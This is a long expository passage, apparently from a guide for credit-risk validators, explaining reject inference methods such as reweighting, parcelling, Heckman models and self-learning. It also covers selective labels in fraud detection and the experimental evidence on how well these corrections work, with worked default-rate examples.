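Whether 5% is a fair guess for the 400 depends on why the officer refused them. Suppose the bank had money for only 600 loans in this band, and the officer approved applications in the order they arrived. If the order of arrival has nothing to do with repayment, the refused applicants would have defaulted at 5% too. Statisticians then say that the outcomes are missing at random. Among people with the same recorded data, the chance of acceptance doesn't depend on whether they would default:

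$$P(A{=}1\mid x,D) = P(A{=}1\mid x)$$

The term "missing at random" is misleading because the bank doesn't have to accept applicants at random. It can approve every application that looks safe and refuse every one that looks risky, as long as it decides using only the recorded data.

Now suppose the officer telephoned each applicant, refused those who sounded worried about losing their jobs, and kept no record of the calls. The 400 refused applicants might then have defaulted at a rate of 15% if they had been given loans, which would mean 60 defaults among them and a true default rate of 9% for the band. These outcomes are missing not at random, because two people with identical forms had different chances of getting a loan for a reason that also affected repayment. The better the officer's judgement, the more the accepted loans understate the band's risk.

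This problem can also arise without telephone calls. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) gives the example of a county court judgment, a British court's record of an unpaid debt. If the bank refuses everyone who has one, the judgment can't be a variable in a scorecard built on accepted loans. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) adds that a bank may lose access to a characteristic its old scorecard used, because of new privacy rules or a change of data provider.

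Refused applicants aren't necessarily riskier, either. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) prefers to call them applicants the bank did not finance, because some were approved but never returned the contract, perhaps after a better offer elsewhere. An employee may also approve someone the scorecard refused after seeing proof that the person is a good risk.

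Researchers disagree about which situation is more common. Ehrhardt and colleagues think missing at random is realistic when a bank applies a score and a cut-off and the model builders still have all the score's inputs. According to the abstract of *Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring* (2012), data on rejected applicants are usually missing not at random. A bank cannot determine which situation applies from its own records, because the test would require the missing outcomes.

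### What each method assumes about the 400

Builders of a scorecard that uses logistic regression, the usual technique, can ignore the refused applicants with little harm if the outcomes are missing at random and the scorecard has the right form. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that this does not hold for decision trees and some other models, because their fit also depends on the mix of applicants.

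The classical methods of reject inference give the following answers for the band. The inputs to the last three rows are invented.

| Method | Defaults it implies among the 400 | Default rate for the band |
|---|---|---|
| Count every refused applicant as a default | 400 | 43% |
| Give each refused applicant the likelier outcome | 0 | 3% |
| Reweighting, extrapolation or fuzzy augmentation | 20 | 5% |
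| Parcelling, with a multiple of 2 | 40 | 7% |
| Outcomes at other lenders | 48 | 7.8% |
| Heckman-type model with two loan officers | about 92 | about 12% |

The method in the top row is crude, and *The Hidden Challenge of Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, a practitioner's blog post, warns that it creates a feedback loop. The new scorecard treats applicants who resemble past rejects as certain to default, so the bank rejects more of them. The next scorecard is then trained on even more rejects counted as defaults.

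### Extrapolation and fuzzy augmentation

In extrapolation, the builders fit a scorecard to the accepted loans and use it to predict the outcomes of the refused applicants. In our band, it predicts a 5% chance of default for everybody, so the 400 refused applicants add 20 expected defaults.

Some builders then use the predictions to label each declined applicant as a good payer or a defaulter, and refit the scorecard on all 1,000 applicants. Somebody with a 5% chance of default is more likely to repay, so labelling by the likelier outcome makes all 400 declined applicants good payers and takes the band's default rate to 3%, the lowest value possible. If the builders instead count anyone with more than a 4% chance of default as a defaulter, the rate rises to 43%. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that labelling by the likelier outcome makes a scorecard overconfident, pushing its predicted probabilities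 towards 0 and 1, even when the outcomes are missing at random and the sample is very large.

Fuzzy augmentation avoids the jump. The steps are:

1. Fit a scorecard to the accepted loans.
2. Use it to predict each refused applicant's probability of default, p.
3. Enter each refused applicant twice, as a default with weight p and as a repaid loan with weight 1 − p.
4. Refit the scorecard on everybody.

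This looks as though it uses the refused applicants, but for a logistic regression Ehrhardt and colleagues prove that the points don't change at all. Logistic regression chooses the points so that the differences between actual outcomes y and predicted probabilities p, multiplied by the characteristics x, sum to zero. With the refused applicants included, the condition is

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} (y_i-p_i)\,x_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{refused}} (\hat y_i-p_i)\,x_i = 0$$

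The original points already make the left-hand sum zero. They also make every term in the other sum zero, because each refused applicant's assigned outcome, ŷ, is the original prediction. The original points therefore solve the enlarged problem. The reported precision does change, because the software treats 1,000 outcomes as known when the bank has observed only 600.

The consumer-finance arm of Crédit Agricole, a French bank, had an internal reject inference method called Twins. The method fits one scorecard for default and another for acceptance, combines the two in a third regression, and then applies fuzzy augmentation. Ehrhardt and colleagues, some of whom worked for the group, found that it produces the same scorecard as fitting on accepted loans alone.

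### Reweighting, and why it fails where the bank accepted no one

Reweighting uses the same idea as the weighting formula for a changed mix of applicants. The builders use all applications to fit a model of acceptance, then weight each accepted applicant by the inverse of their estimated chance of acceptance. They then refit the default scorecard with these weights. Banasik and Crook call this "augmentation", although it is quite different from fuzzy augmentation.

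Each accepted applicant in our band had a 60% chance of acceptance, so each counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, applicants. The 600 borrowers represent 1,000 applicants and their 30 defaults represent 50, so the default rate is still 5%. Reweighting changes only the balance between bands. Borrowers in a band where the bank accepted 90% of applicants get a weight of 1.11, so our band has relatively more influence on the refitted scorecard.

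Reweighting can help if the scorecard has the wrong functional form. Suppose the risk of default rises slowly with debt at first and then steeply. A straight line fitted mainly to borrowers with little debt will be too flat for applicants with a lot of it. Giving more weight to the few heavily indebted borrowers makes the line steeper but the estimates less precise. If a straight line is correct, reweighting reduces precision without any benefit. Either way, the method assumes that accepted and refused applicants whose application forms contain the same information are equally likely to default.

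Reweighting also can't make up for kinds of applicant missing from the sample, like the students the bank didn't lend to in 2024. If the bank applies a strict cut-off, it has accepted nobody below it, so the sample contains no one who can be given more weight to represent those applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues give the example of people without jobs, whom the lender never finances.

Builders may not notice that their accepted applicants don't represent the rejects, because their acceptance model will usually find a few who look like rejects. Banasik and Crook had rare data from a lender that had accepted virtually everyone, so they could simulate a strict lender and still know every outcome. The simulated lender accepted 1,289 of 6,446 applicants. It accepted only 37 of the 4,641 people in the group with the lowest estimated chances of acceptance, so in the weighted sample each of the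 37 had to stand for about 125 people. Six of the 37, or 16%, turned out to be bad payers, compared with 39% of all the applicants the simulated lender refused. The weighted sample would contain plenty of people who looked risky, but too few bad payers.

A better model of acceptance doesn't solve this. If it predicted the bank's decisions perfectly, every accepted applicant would have an acceptance probability of one, so the weights would all be equal.

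*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) shows how much information weighting can lose, using records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new customers. The largest weight was 307, and by the rule of thumb for effective sample size, the 4,000 weighted loans carried about as much information as 342 unweighted ones. Dropping the 3,872 new customers would make the weights much less extreme, but they are the applicants the bank most needs to learn about, because it refused most of them.

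### Parcelling

Builders who think refused applicants were riskier than accepted borrowers with similar scores can use parcelling. They divide applicants into score bands, multiply the default rate of accepted borrowers in each band by a chosen factor, and assign the resulting rate to the band's refused applicants. They then either label refused applicants at random to match that rate or split each one into two weighted records, as in fuzzy augmentation. Finally, they refit the scorecard.

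With a factor of k, our band's default rate is

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times k \times 5\% = 3\% + 2k\%$$

A factor of 2 gives 7%, and a factor of 3 gives 9%, which is correct for the officer who made telephone calls. Ehrhardt and colleagues used a factor of 1.15 in their experiments and describe it as common in-house practice. It would give our band 5.3%.

Parcelling can therefore handle outcomes that are missing not at random if the builders choose the right factor, as Kozodoi and colleagues also note. But k = 0 gives a default rate of 3% and k = 20 gives 43%, so every rate in the original range corresponds to some value of k. The bank doesn't know which value is right and can't estimate it from the accepted loans. Parcelling may still help, because people who worked with the loan officers might have a sensible opinion about k.

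### Outcomes at other lenders

A person refused by one bank often borrows from another, and a credit bureau may have a record of that loan. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) measured the risk of rejected applicants by following the credit reports of approved and rejected people over time. More than 90% of the applicants in its sample had at least one loan product on their reports.

Suppose our bank finds that 300 of the 400 refused applicants took a loan elsewhere and that 36 of them, or 12%, defaulted. If the 100 it can't trace would have defaulted at the same rate, the refused applicants account for 48 defaults and the band's default rate is 7.8%. If the bank assumes nothing about the 100, the rate is between 6.6% and 16.6%. This range spans 10 percentage points instead of 40, so this method reduces the uncertainty much more than methods that rework the bank's own data.

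The narrower range still depends on people repaying another lender as they would have repaid this one. The blog post mentioned above points out that a different lender, limit or set of terms can change how people pay. A borrower may keep paying a car loan to avoid losing the car but miss payments on an unsecured loan. The 100 people without a loan elsewhere are probably worse risks than the 300 with one, since other lenders may have refused them too.

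Not every bank can get credit bureau data on rejected applicants. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) states that buying it can be unrealistic for some institutions, and Ehrhardt and colleagues note that such data isn't available in France.

### Heckman-type models

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for a selected sample by modelling the selection and the outcome together. His original model was for continuous outcomes such as wages. For loans, researchers usually use a later version by Meng and Schmidt, in which the outcome is either default or repayment:

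$$\text{Selection:}\quad a^* = x_2^{\top}\gamma + \varepsilon_2, \qquad A = 1 \text{ if } a^* \ge 0$$

$$\text{Outcome:}\quad d^* = x_1^{\top}\beta + \varepsilon_1, \qquad D = 1 \text{ if } d^* \ge 0$$

x₂ contains the recorded characteristics that affect acceptance, and x₁ those that affect default. The bank observes D only when A = 1. ε₂ represents the officer's unrecorded reasons for accepting an applicant, and ε₁ the unrecorded causes of default. The model assumes that these two errors follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ.

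If the officer can spot people who are heading for trouble, applicants with a high ε₂ tend to have a low ε₁, and ρ is negative. The default rate among accepted applicants is

$$P(D{=}1\mid A{=}1,x) = \frac{\Phi_2(x_1^{\top}\beta,\;x_2^{\top}\gamma;\;\rho)}{\Phi(x_2^{\top}\gamma)}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ₂ its two-dimensional version. When ρ is zero, this reduces to the ordinary default rate for the whole band, and the accepted loans aren't misleading.

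In our band, 60% of applicants were accepted and 5% of those defaulted. The default rate for all applicants in the band would be 5% if ρ = 0, 6.7% if ρ = −0.2, and 11.7% if ρ = −0.5. All three values of ρ fit the 600 approved loans and 30 defaults exactly, so the bank needs other information to estimate ρ.

The standard solution uses a variable that affects acceptance but not default. Suppose a strict and a lenient loan officer handled the band's applications, and the bank randomly assigned 500 to each. Assignment to the strict officer lowers an applicant's chance of getting a loan but doesn't change their chance of repaying one.

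| | Applications | Accepted | Defaults | Default rate of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 500 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Lenient officer | 500 | 400 | 26 | 6.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 30 | 5% |

The totals are the same as before, but the bank can now learn something about applicants near the margin. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the additional 200 people account for 22 defaults, a rate of 11%. The officers evidently use information that predicts default and isn't on the form. The lenient officer's half also narrows the range, because its default rate must be between 5.2% (26 in 500) and 25.2% (126 in 500). Since the bank assigned applications at random, the whole band's rate should be in that range too, apart from sampling error.

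The Heckman-type model, fitted to these figures, gives a ρ of about −0.6 and a default rate of about 12% for the band. That rate depends on an estimate that roughly 35 of the 100 people the lenient officer refused would have defaulted. The bank has no repayment record for anybody like them, so the estimate comes from the assumed bell curve. A different curve could give another answer anywhere in the range.

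Disagreement between decision-makers is useful outside lending too. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes how Lakkaraju and colleagues used it in 2017 to study what they called the selective-labels problem, in which a decision rule determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Banks rarely assign applications at random, and other variables that affect acceptance may also be related to default. For example, a bank may raise its monthly lending target when the economy is strong and borrowers are safer. Builders can run the model without a variable that affects only acceptance, but the estimate of ρ then depends entirely on the assumed curve and the form of the equations.

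The model also cannot correct the bias if the bank followed its rule exactly, because there is then no ε₂. Banasik and Crook show that the outcomes can still be missing not at random in this case. For example, if the bank refuses everyone with a court judgment and the new scorecard omits judgments, accepted and refused applicants with the same x₁ differ in risk, but the correlation that the model corrects for is zero.

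A related method needs the reverse kind of variable, called a shadow variable, which predicts default but has no effect of its own on acceptance. Bücker proves that if a lender accepts people according to a score built to predict repayment, no characteristic that improves the score can qualify, because the lender would already be using it. The original analysis of the German bank's data, which Bücker co-wrote, chose months at the current address because it barely affected acceptance. But it also barely predicted default, with a chi-square statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. With a variable this weak, the nominal 95% range for how much the bank favoured good payers over bad ones with identical application forms ran from 1.6 to about 630,000 times the odds of acceptance.

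### Can reject inference work without outside information?

In *Can reject inference ever work?*, Hand and Henley (1993) reviewed the methods of the time and argued that a bank can't infer from accepted applicants alone how rejected ones would behave, so any method needs either outside information or an assumption the bank can't test.

Two banks could have the same 1,000 application forms, 600 approvals and 30 defaults, even if the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 5% at one bank and 50% at the other. A method that uses only these records must give both banks the same estimate of that rate, so it is wrong for at least one of them. Neither better software nor a larger sample can change this. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite a similar general result that for every model in which outcomes are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random that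 fits the observed data equally well.

A validator therefore can't approve a reject inference method based on its score on held-back loans, because those borrowers were all accepted. Testing it on refused applicants with inferred outcomes is worse, because the method being tested produced those outcomes. Ehrhardt and colleagues call such results deceptive.

Practitioners reasonably reply that the bank must have some scorecard, and that leaving out the refused applicants is also an assumption. For a logistic regression, it means assuming they are no riskier than accepted applicants who gave the same answers on the application form. That is hard to believe if experienced officers turned them away, and a multiple of 2 chosen by somebody who knows the officers may well be closer to the truth than the multiple of 1 this assumption implies. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit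 Scoring* (2020) describes reject inference as typically the final stage of building a scorecard, but acknowledges that when outcomes are missing not at random, the inference relies entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test it.

I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hand and Henley's argument rules out learning k from the accepted loans, but a practitioner who chooses k from knowledge of the officers is using information those loans don't contain. The practitioner still can't present the resulting 7% as a finding from the data.

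For a validator, a range of multiples is more useful than a single one. If the bank is confident that refused applicants default at between one and four times the accepted rate, the band's default rate is between 5% and 11%. Suppose the new scorecard would approve the whole band automatically, and the bank loses money when the default rate is above 8%. Approving the band would then lose money if the multiple is above 2.5. The validator can ask the officers whom they refused and why, and judge whether those applicants could have been two and a half times as risky as the accepted ones.

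Bücker did something similar for the German bank's scorecard, using its 5,908 applications from existing customers. Nine of the scorecard's coefficients were statistically significant when estimated from accepted loans. Bücker then allowed for the possibility that good payers were up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad payers with identical application forms. Under that assumption, only one coefficient, for the lowest credit-bureau class, kept its sign with 95% confidence. Three of the nine already failed that test when outcomes were assumed to be missing at random, because the estimates had to cover the refused applicants as well.

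### Blocked payments and investigated alerts

Fraud models have the same gap in their data, because a blocked payment never appears on a statement for a customer to dispute. If a bank blocks 400 of 1,000 payments with the same fraud score, and 5% of the other 600 prove fraudulent, the fraud rate for all 1,000 is again somewhere between 3% and 43%.

The payments company Stripe explained in a talk abstract published by PyData that if it trained only on payments it hadn't blocked, the training set would contain too little fraud, and new models wouldn't learn to detect the kinds that the old model had been stopping. A bank that replaced its old model with one trained this way would let those frauds through again.

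The payments that do go through have selective labels too. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on that of their industrial partner. Fixed rules block the payments that look most obviously fraudulent. A statistical model and a set of expert rules then score the authorized payments, and investigators telephone the cardholders about the few most suspicious ones. These calls provide nearly all the recent labels. For the other payments, the bank relies on customers' complaints, so a fraud that neither the investigators nor the cardholder noticed enters the training data as a genuine payment.

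The selection is therefore the reverse of that in lending, where the bank learns most about the applicants it considered safest. Suppose investigators check 100 of a day's 100,000 payments and find 40 frauds. A model trained only on those 100 cases would see 40% fraud and hardly any typical legitimate payments. It would also learn little about frauds that the current model scores as safe, because nobody investigates them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on older labels that arrived after a delay, then combine their predictions.

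In *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, Dhama (2026) follows 10,000 hypothetical frauds among a million payments on a card network. The network declines 4,000 of the frauds. Of the 6,000 it approves, 2,000 are never reported, and the reports on another 1,500 arrive too late for training. About 200 of the remaining 2,500 have wrong labels, which leaves 2,300 usable examples and an apparent fraud rate of about 0.24% instead of 1%.

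Dhama, who works at Mastercard, proposes correcting for each stage in turn by combining inverse-probability weights with predicted outcomes. The method assumes that the labels at each stage are missing at random, given what the network has recorded by then. This is plausible for some of the delays, which depend on things like the card issuer and country. It is harder to defend for declined payments, and if a fixed rule blocks every payment of some kind, there are no approved payments of that kind to weight.

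*SR-Fraud* (2026) instead uses the known outcomes of payments at one risk level as a proxy for the outcomes of blocked payments at a higher one. This resembles parcelling with the multiple taken from a neighbouring band. In a test where the true labels were available, using the proxy led to the release of the same type of blocked payment as using the true labels, but across a slightly broader band. The proxy still doesn't show whether any individual blocked payment was fraudulent.

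## What experiments show about reject inference

To test whether reject inference works, researchers need repayment data on people a lender would normally refuse, which ordinary lending records don't contain. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files from LendingClub, an American online lender. For 2012, the files contain 53,367 loans with a final outcome and 337,277 rejected applications without one. The loan amounts in the two groups aren't directly comparable either, because LendingClub could reduce a borrower's request before issuing the loan, while a rejected application shows the full request.

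Most researchers have therefore tested their corrections on accepted loans, according to Kozodoi and colleagues, who surveyed the literature. A few had better data.

### Lending to people the bank would refuse

A lender can get the missing outcomes by accepting nearly everyone for a while. The lender that supplied Banasik and Crook with data occasionally did this and absorbed the losses. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes high-volume lenders that briefly approved all applicants but gave low credit limits to those they would otherwise have refused. Low limits reduce the losses, but a person who can repay $300 may not be able to repay $5,000.

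A lender can instead accept a small number of applicants at random. Monedo, an online lender formerly called Kreditech, made 1,967 small loans in Spain without scoring the applicants. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those the lender had accepted in the normal way.

Kozodoi and colleagues, some of whom worked for Monedo, don't give the cost of this sample, but we can estimate it from the loan terms they assume elsewhere. On a $375 loan with 17.33% interest, where a default costs the lender half of what is owed, a 66% default rate means an average loss of about $80 per loan, or about $158,000 for the whole sample. With $5,000 loans on the same terms, the sample would cost about $2.1 million. Some of these applicants would have got a loan anyway, so the extra cost of choosing at random is smaller.

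### The lender that accepted almost everyone

The older studies used applications from 1997. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, Crook and Banasik (2002) used data on 12,208 applicants, almost all of whom had received credit. They counted a borrower as bad if the lender sent the account to debt recovery within 12 months. The data also showed which applicants the lender would normally have accepted, so they could build one scorecard from those applicants and another from everyone, and test both on the full range of applicants.

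They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen good payer. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 and perfect scores have 1. The scorecard built on normally accepted applicants reached 0.7818 and the one built on everyone reached 0.7837, so reject inference had almost no room to improve the ranking. The lender normally accepted two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those accepted turned out bad, so the accepted loans already contained plenty of information about bad payers.

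Crook and Banasik then simulated stricter lenders. As a stand-in for an older scorecard, they built an acceptance rule from the Scottish applicants and used it to rank the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants. The table gives the percentage of people each new scorecard classified correctly.

| Share accepted | Tested on accepted applicants | Tested on all applicants | All applicants, with the right cut-off | All applicants, after reweighting |
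|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 70.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| 80% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.8% |
| 100% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.5% | 73.7% |

The strictest lender would have expected its scorecard to be right 89% of the time, but it was right for only 70% of all applicants. Predicting that everyone would repay would have been right for almost as many, 66.6%. Crook and Banasik call the difference between the 89% and 70% results the "accept analysis delusion".

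Even with the repayment records of everyone it refused, the strictest lender could have raised 70.2% only to 73.7%. A better cut-off alone would have achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Only 11% of the people the lender accepted were bad payers, and Crook and Banasik set the cut-off so that the scorecard predicted the right number of them in that group. A third of all applicants were bad payers, so this cut-off was much too lenient for applicants as a whole. A lender that knew this overall rate could have corrected the cut-off without changing the scorecard's points.

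Reweighting made the two strictest lenders' scorecards worse and helped the others only slightly. Extrapolation changed the results by less than half a percentage point, and Crook and Banasik judged it "both useless and harmless".

In their 2007 paper, Banasik and Crook tried the Heckman-type model on the same data. For the strictest lender, its AUC was 0.7844, compared with 0.7842 for the same kind of model without the correction. The estimated correlation between the unrecorded causes of acceptance and default was close to zero, so the model had almost nothing to correct. When they combined the model with reweighting, accuracy fell to 56.8%, well below the accuracy of predicting that everyone would repay. They write that their 2003 study with Thomas found a "distinct but modest" scope for reject inference, and that the Heckman-type model achieved only a little of it.

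These results come from one credit product and a simulated acceptance rule. Banasik and Crook expect reject inference to do better where acceptance decisions are based on a lot of information about repayment that the new scorecard lacks. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about a bank whose loan officers telephone applicants and may learn things the scorecard doesn't include.

### Self-learning

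Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a method that labels only some of the refused applicants. It adapts self-learning, in which a model labels the cases it is surest about, adds them to its own training data and repeats the process. They had published a first version in 2019. The 2024 version works as follows:

1. Train an algorithm on the accepted loans to measure how much each refused applicant resembles them. Drop the refused applicants who resemble them least, because predictions for those people are unreliable, and those who resemble them most, because they add little information.
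2. Fit a logistic regression to the accepted loans and use it to score a random sample of the remaining refused applicants.
3. Label the safest-looking as good and the riskiest-looking as bad, and leave the rest unlabelled. Label more people bad than good, since refused applicants are probably riskier.
4. Add the labelled people to the training data and fit the actual scorecard, which uses gradient boosting (a combination of many small decision trees).
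5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scorecard stops improving, nobody is left whom the regression can label confidently, or the number of rounds reaches a limit. Keep the best scorecard.

A simple regression does the labelling because its probabilities are more reliable and it can extrapolate to incomes or debts outside the range of the accepted loans, which decision trees can't do.

Self-learning uses no outside information about how refused applicants repay, so Hand and Henley's objection still applies. If officers refused people for reasons missing from the form, the method can label those people wrongly with high confidence. It may still help a scorecard made of decision trees, which are sensitive to the mix of applicants.

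Kozodoi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial applicants, whose characteristics they drew from different mixtures of normal distributions for good and bad payers. A simulated lender accepted the applicants with the best scores, observed their outcomes and refitted its scorecard, for 500 rounds in each of 100 trials. They measured the bad rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the scorecard rated safest. Training only on accepted loans raised this rate by six percentage points on average, and self-learning reversed about a quarter of that increase. Self-learning helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, in a population where 70% were bad. When staff overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions for reasons the data didn't record, the Heckman-type model did better.

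For the test on real data, Kozodoi and colleagues had 39,579 accepted and 18,047 refused applications to Monedo, with 2,409 characteristics each, and used the 1,967 random loans only for testing. The accepted and refused files can't be a complete record of the population behind the random loans. In those files the lender accepted 69% of applicants, so even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been 58%, not the 66% found among the random loans. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. At those rates, an overall default rate of 66% means that 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted.

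The table shows the main results on the random loans. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The last column is the bad rate among the safest-looking 20% to 40% of loans.

| Training method | AUC | Brier score | Bad rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.798 | 0.182 | 23.9% |
| Count every refused applicant as bad | 0.668 | 0.235 | 31.4% |
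| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 0.212 | 30.2% |
| Heckman-type model with gradient boosting | 0.803 | 0.183 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 0.180 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 0.184 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning | 0.817 | 0.176 | 22.1% |

Self-learning reduced defaults by about 18 per 1,000 loans. Reweighting, the next best method on this measure, reduced them by about 4. Several corrections made results much worse. One of these, which used a deep neural network to find a representation in which the accepted loans looked less biased, had an AUC of only 0.730 and a bad rate of 30.6%.

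The gain from self-learning is statistically significant by their tests, but the tests repeatedly resample the same 1,967 people, so they can't show how much the result would vary with a different group. If the scorecard accepts 30% of the 1,967, about 590 people, the difference between 23.9% and 22.1% is roughly ten defaults. I think this is good evidence that self-learning helped Monedo a little, but weak evidence about how much it would help a bank with different customers and far fewer defaults.

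### Testing a scorecard when outcomes are missing

Kozodoi and colleagues found a larger benefit from correcting the test than from correcting the training data. Their method, which they call Bayesian evaluation, puts refused applicants back into the validation sample:

1. Combine accepted loans and refused applicants from the same period, in the proportions found among all applicants.
2. Use an existing scorecard to give each refused applicant a probability of default.
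3. Draw an outcome for each refused applicant at random with that probability, and calculate the new scorecard's performance on the whole sample.
4. Repeat the draws and average the results until the average settles.

On the random loans, the researchers compared the performance each method predicted with the actual performance. For the bad rate among accepted applicants, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points when they tested only on accepted loans, 3.2 with reweighting and 1.3 with Bayesian evaluation. For the AUC, the typical error fell from 0.123 with accepted loans alone to 0.011 with Bayesian evaluation. A "doubly robust" estimator, which combines weights with predicted outcomes as Dhama's method does, had an error of 11.7 points for the bad rate, although the researchers had to modify it for credit data.

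The method depends on the probabilities in step 2. If the existing scorecard gives everybody in the previous section's band of 1,000 applicants a 5% chance of default, the method estimates a default rate of 5%, even if the officer refused the riskiest people after phoning them and the true rate is 9%. It works better across bands, because refused applicants mostly have worse scores and so get higher probabilities of default. In the simulations, Bayesian evaluation became less accurate when unrecorded information affected acceptance but still beat testing on accepted loans alone.

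This partly answers the objection that inferred outcomes make a test circular. The outcomes come from an existing scorecard rather than the method being tested. Kozodoi and colleagues could also check the results against real repayments, which a bank can't do unless it has granted some loans at random.

They conclude that reject inference has "modest potential" and that correcting the evaluation is much more promising. In their profit calculations, self-learning adds at most 2.07 cents per dollar lent, while Bayesian evaluation adds at most 5.67 cents when the lender uses it to choose what share of applicants to accept. Their figure of $29.27 in extra profit per $375 loan must be wrong, since 5.67% of $375 is about $21, and their claim of an eight percent improvement appears to rest on it. It is still plausible that correcting the evaluation helps more than reject inference, and this fits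 the 1997 data, where most of the available gain came from choosing a better cut-off.

### Why a test on accepted loans misleads

Tests on accepted loans can greatly underestimate a scorecard's bad rate. For the simulated lender in the 2024 study, they predicted a bad rate of about 1.4%, but the rate among the people the scorecard selected from all applicants was about 21%.

Testing on accepted loans doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) used the same lender's data and found that an uncorrected scorecard had an AUC of 0.730 on accepted loans but 0.801 on the random ones. Accepted borrowers resemble one another, which makes them harder to rank. But the model also learned from people like them, which makes them easier to predict, and this effect was presumably the stronger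 one for the strict lenders in the 1997 data. The accepted loans did make the 2019 scorecard look better on another measure, the default rate among the 30% of people it rated safest, which was 15.6% on accepted loans and 20.6% in the random sample.

Tests on accepted loans can also make the wrong method look better. Counting every refused applicant as bad raised the AUC on accepted loans from 0.730 to 0.733, but lowered it on the random loans from 0.801 to 0.680. The rankings of 28 versions of self-learning on the two samples had practically zero correlation.

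For lenders without random loans, the 2019 study proposed a measure called kickout. It looks at which borrowers with known outcomes the scorecard would stop accepting after reject inference, because refused applicants take their places:

$$\text{kickout} = \frac{K_B/p_B - K_G/(1-p_B)}{S_B/p_B}$$

Here S_B is the number of bad borrowers the original scorecard selected, and p_B is the proportion of its selections who were bad. K_B and K_G are the numbers of bad and good borrowers the new scorecard drops from that group. If the original scorecard selected 100 people, 20 of them bad, and the new one drops 5 bad and 8 good borrowers, kickout is (5/0.2 − 8/0.8)/100, or 0.15. Rankings by kickout had a correlation of 0.41 with rankings on the random loans, so kickout is useful but far from a substitute for real outcomes.

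### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract from Edinburgh, describes a field still divided between people who attribute any benefit to chance and people who expect moderate gains.

*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a method, related to self-learning, that labels refused applicants only if they are not outliers and the model is confident about them. It also introduces a measure based on kickout. A later abstract, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports that the method outperforms established ones on that measure and has a competitive AUC, but that there is a trade-off between the two. A better kickout score is only indirect evidence that the method labelled the refused applicants correctly.

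Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that when lenders repeatedly retrain their scorecards on the people they accepted, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases that a model finds, collapses. Accuracy can be high even when recall is low. For example, in a sample with 5% defaults, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 95% accurate but finds no defaulters.

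They also tested a remedy, which was to approve some refused applicants and observe what happened. In experiments on three real datasets, approving 2% to 5% of them was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Approving none of them was best for accuracy, but approving some improved the quality of the lender's rejections. This supports random acceptances more than it supports reject inference.

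### When to accept the bias and when to ask for random loans

A validator can reasonably accept an uncorrected scorecard if the bank approves most applicants, its decisions follow the recorded data, and the accepted loans include many defaults. The 1997 lender met these conditions, at least approximately. The bias also doesn't matter if the bank will use the new scorecard only on people who have already passed the old rules, because those people are the target population.

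Random acceptances are worth demanding when the bank refuses most applicants, lets officers override the score, or plans to lend to people it now refuses. They are also valuable when the bank uses the predicted probabilities to set prices as well as to rank applicants.

Suppose the bank lends to 100 of the band's 400 refused applicants, chosen at random, and 15 default. If a default costs $2,300 and a repaid loan earns $200, the bank loses $17,500 on these loans. Allowing for sampling error, the default rate among the refused applicants is between roughly 9% and 24%. This narrows the range for the whole band's default rate from 3% to 43% before the experiment to about 6.5% to 12.4% after it.

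The number of random loans matters more than the percentage approved. Approving 5% of the 400 would mean only 20 loans, and three defaults among 20 are compatible with a default rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. A bank can also save money by choosing mainly from applicants just below the cut-off, provided it records each person's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It would then learn little about applicants far below the cut-off, but it is unlikely to lend to them anyway.

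With an 18-month outcome window, the results will usually arrive too late for the scorecard under review. In the meantime, the validator can ask for a test that includes refused applicants under several assumptions about their default rates. The validator can also advise the bank to lower its cut-off only in small steps.

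## The view that the check has no meaning for a general-purpose model

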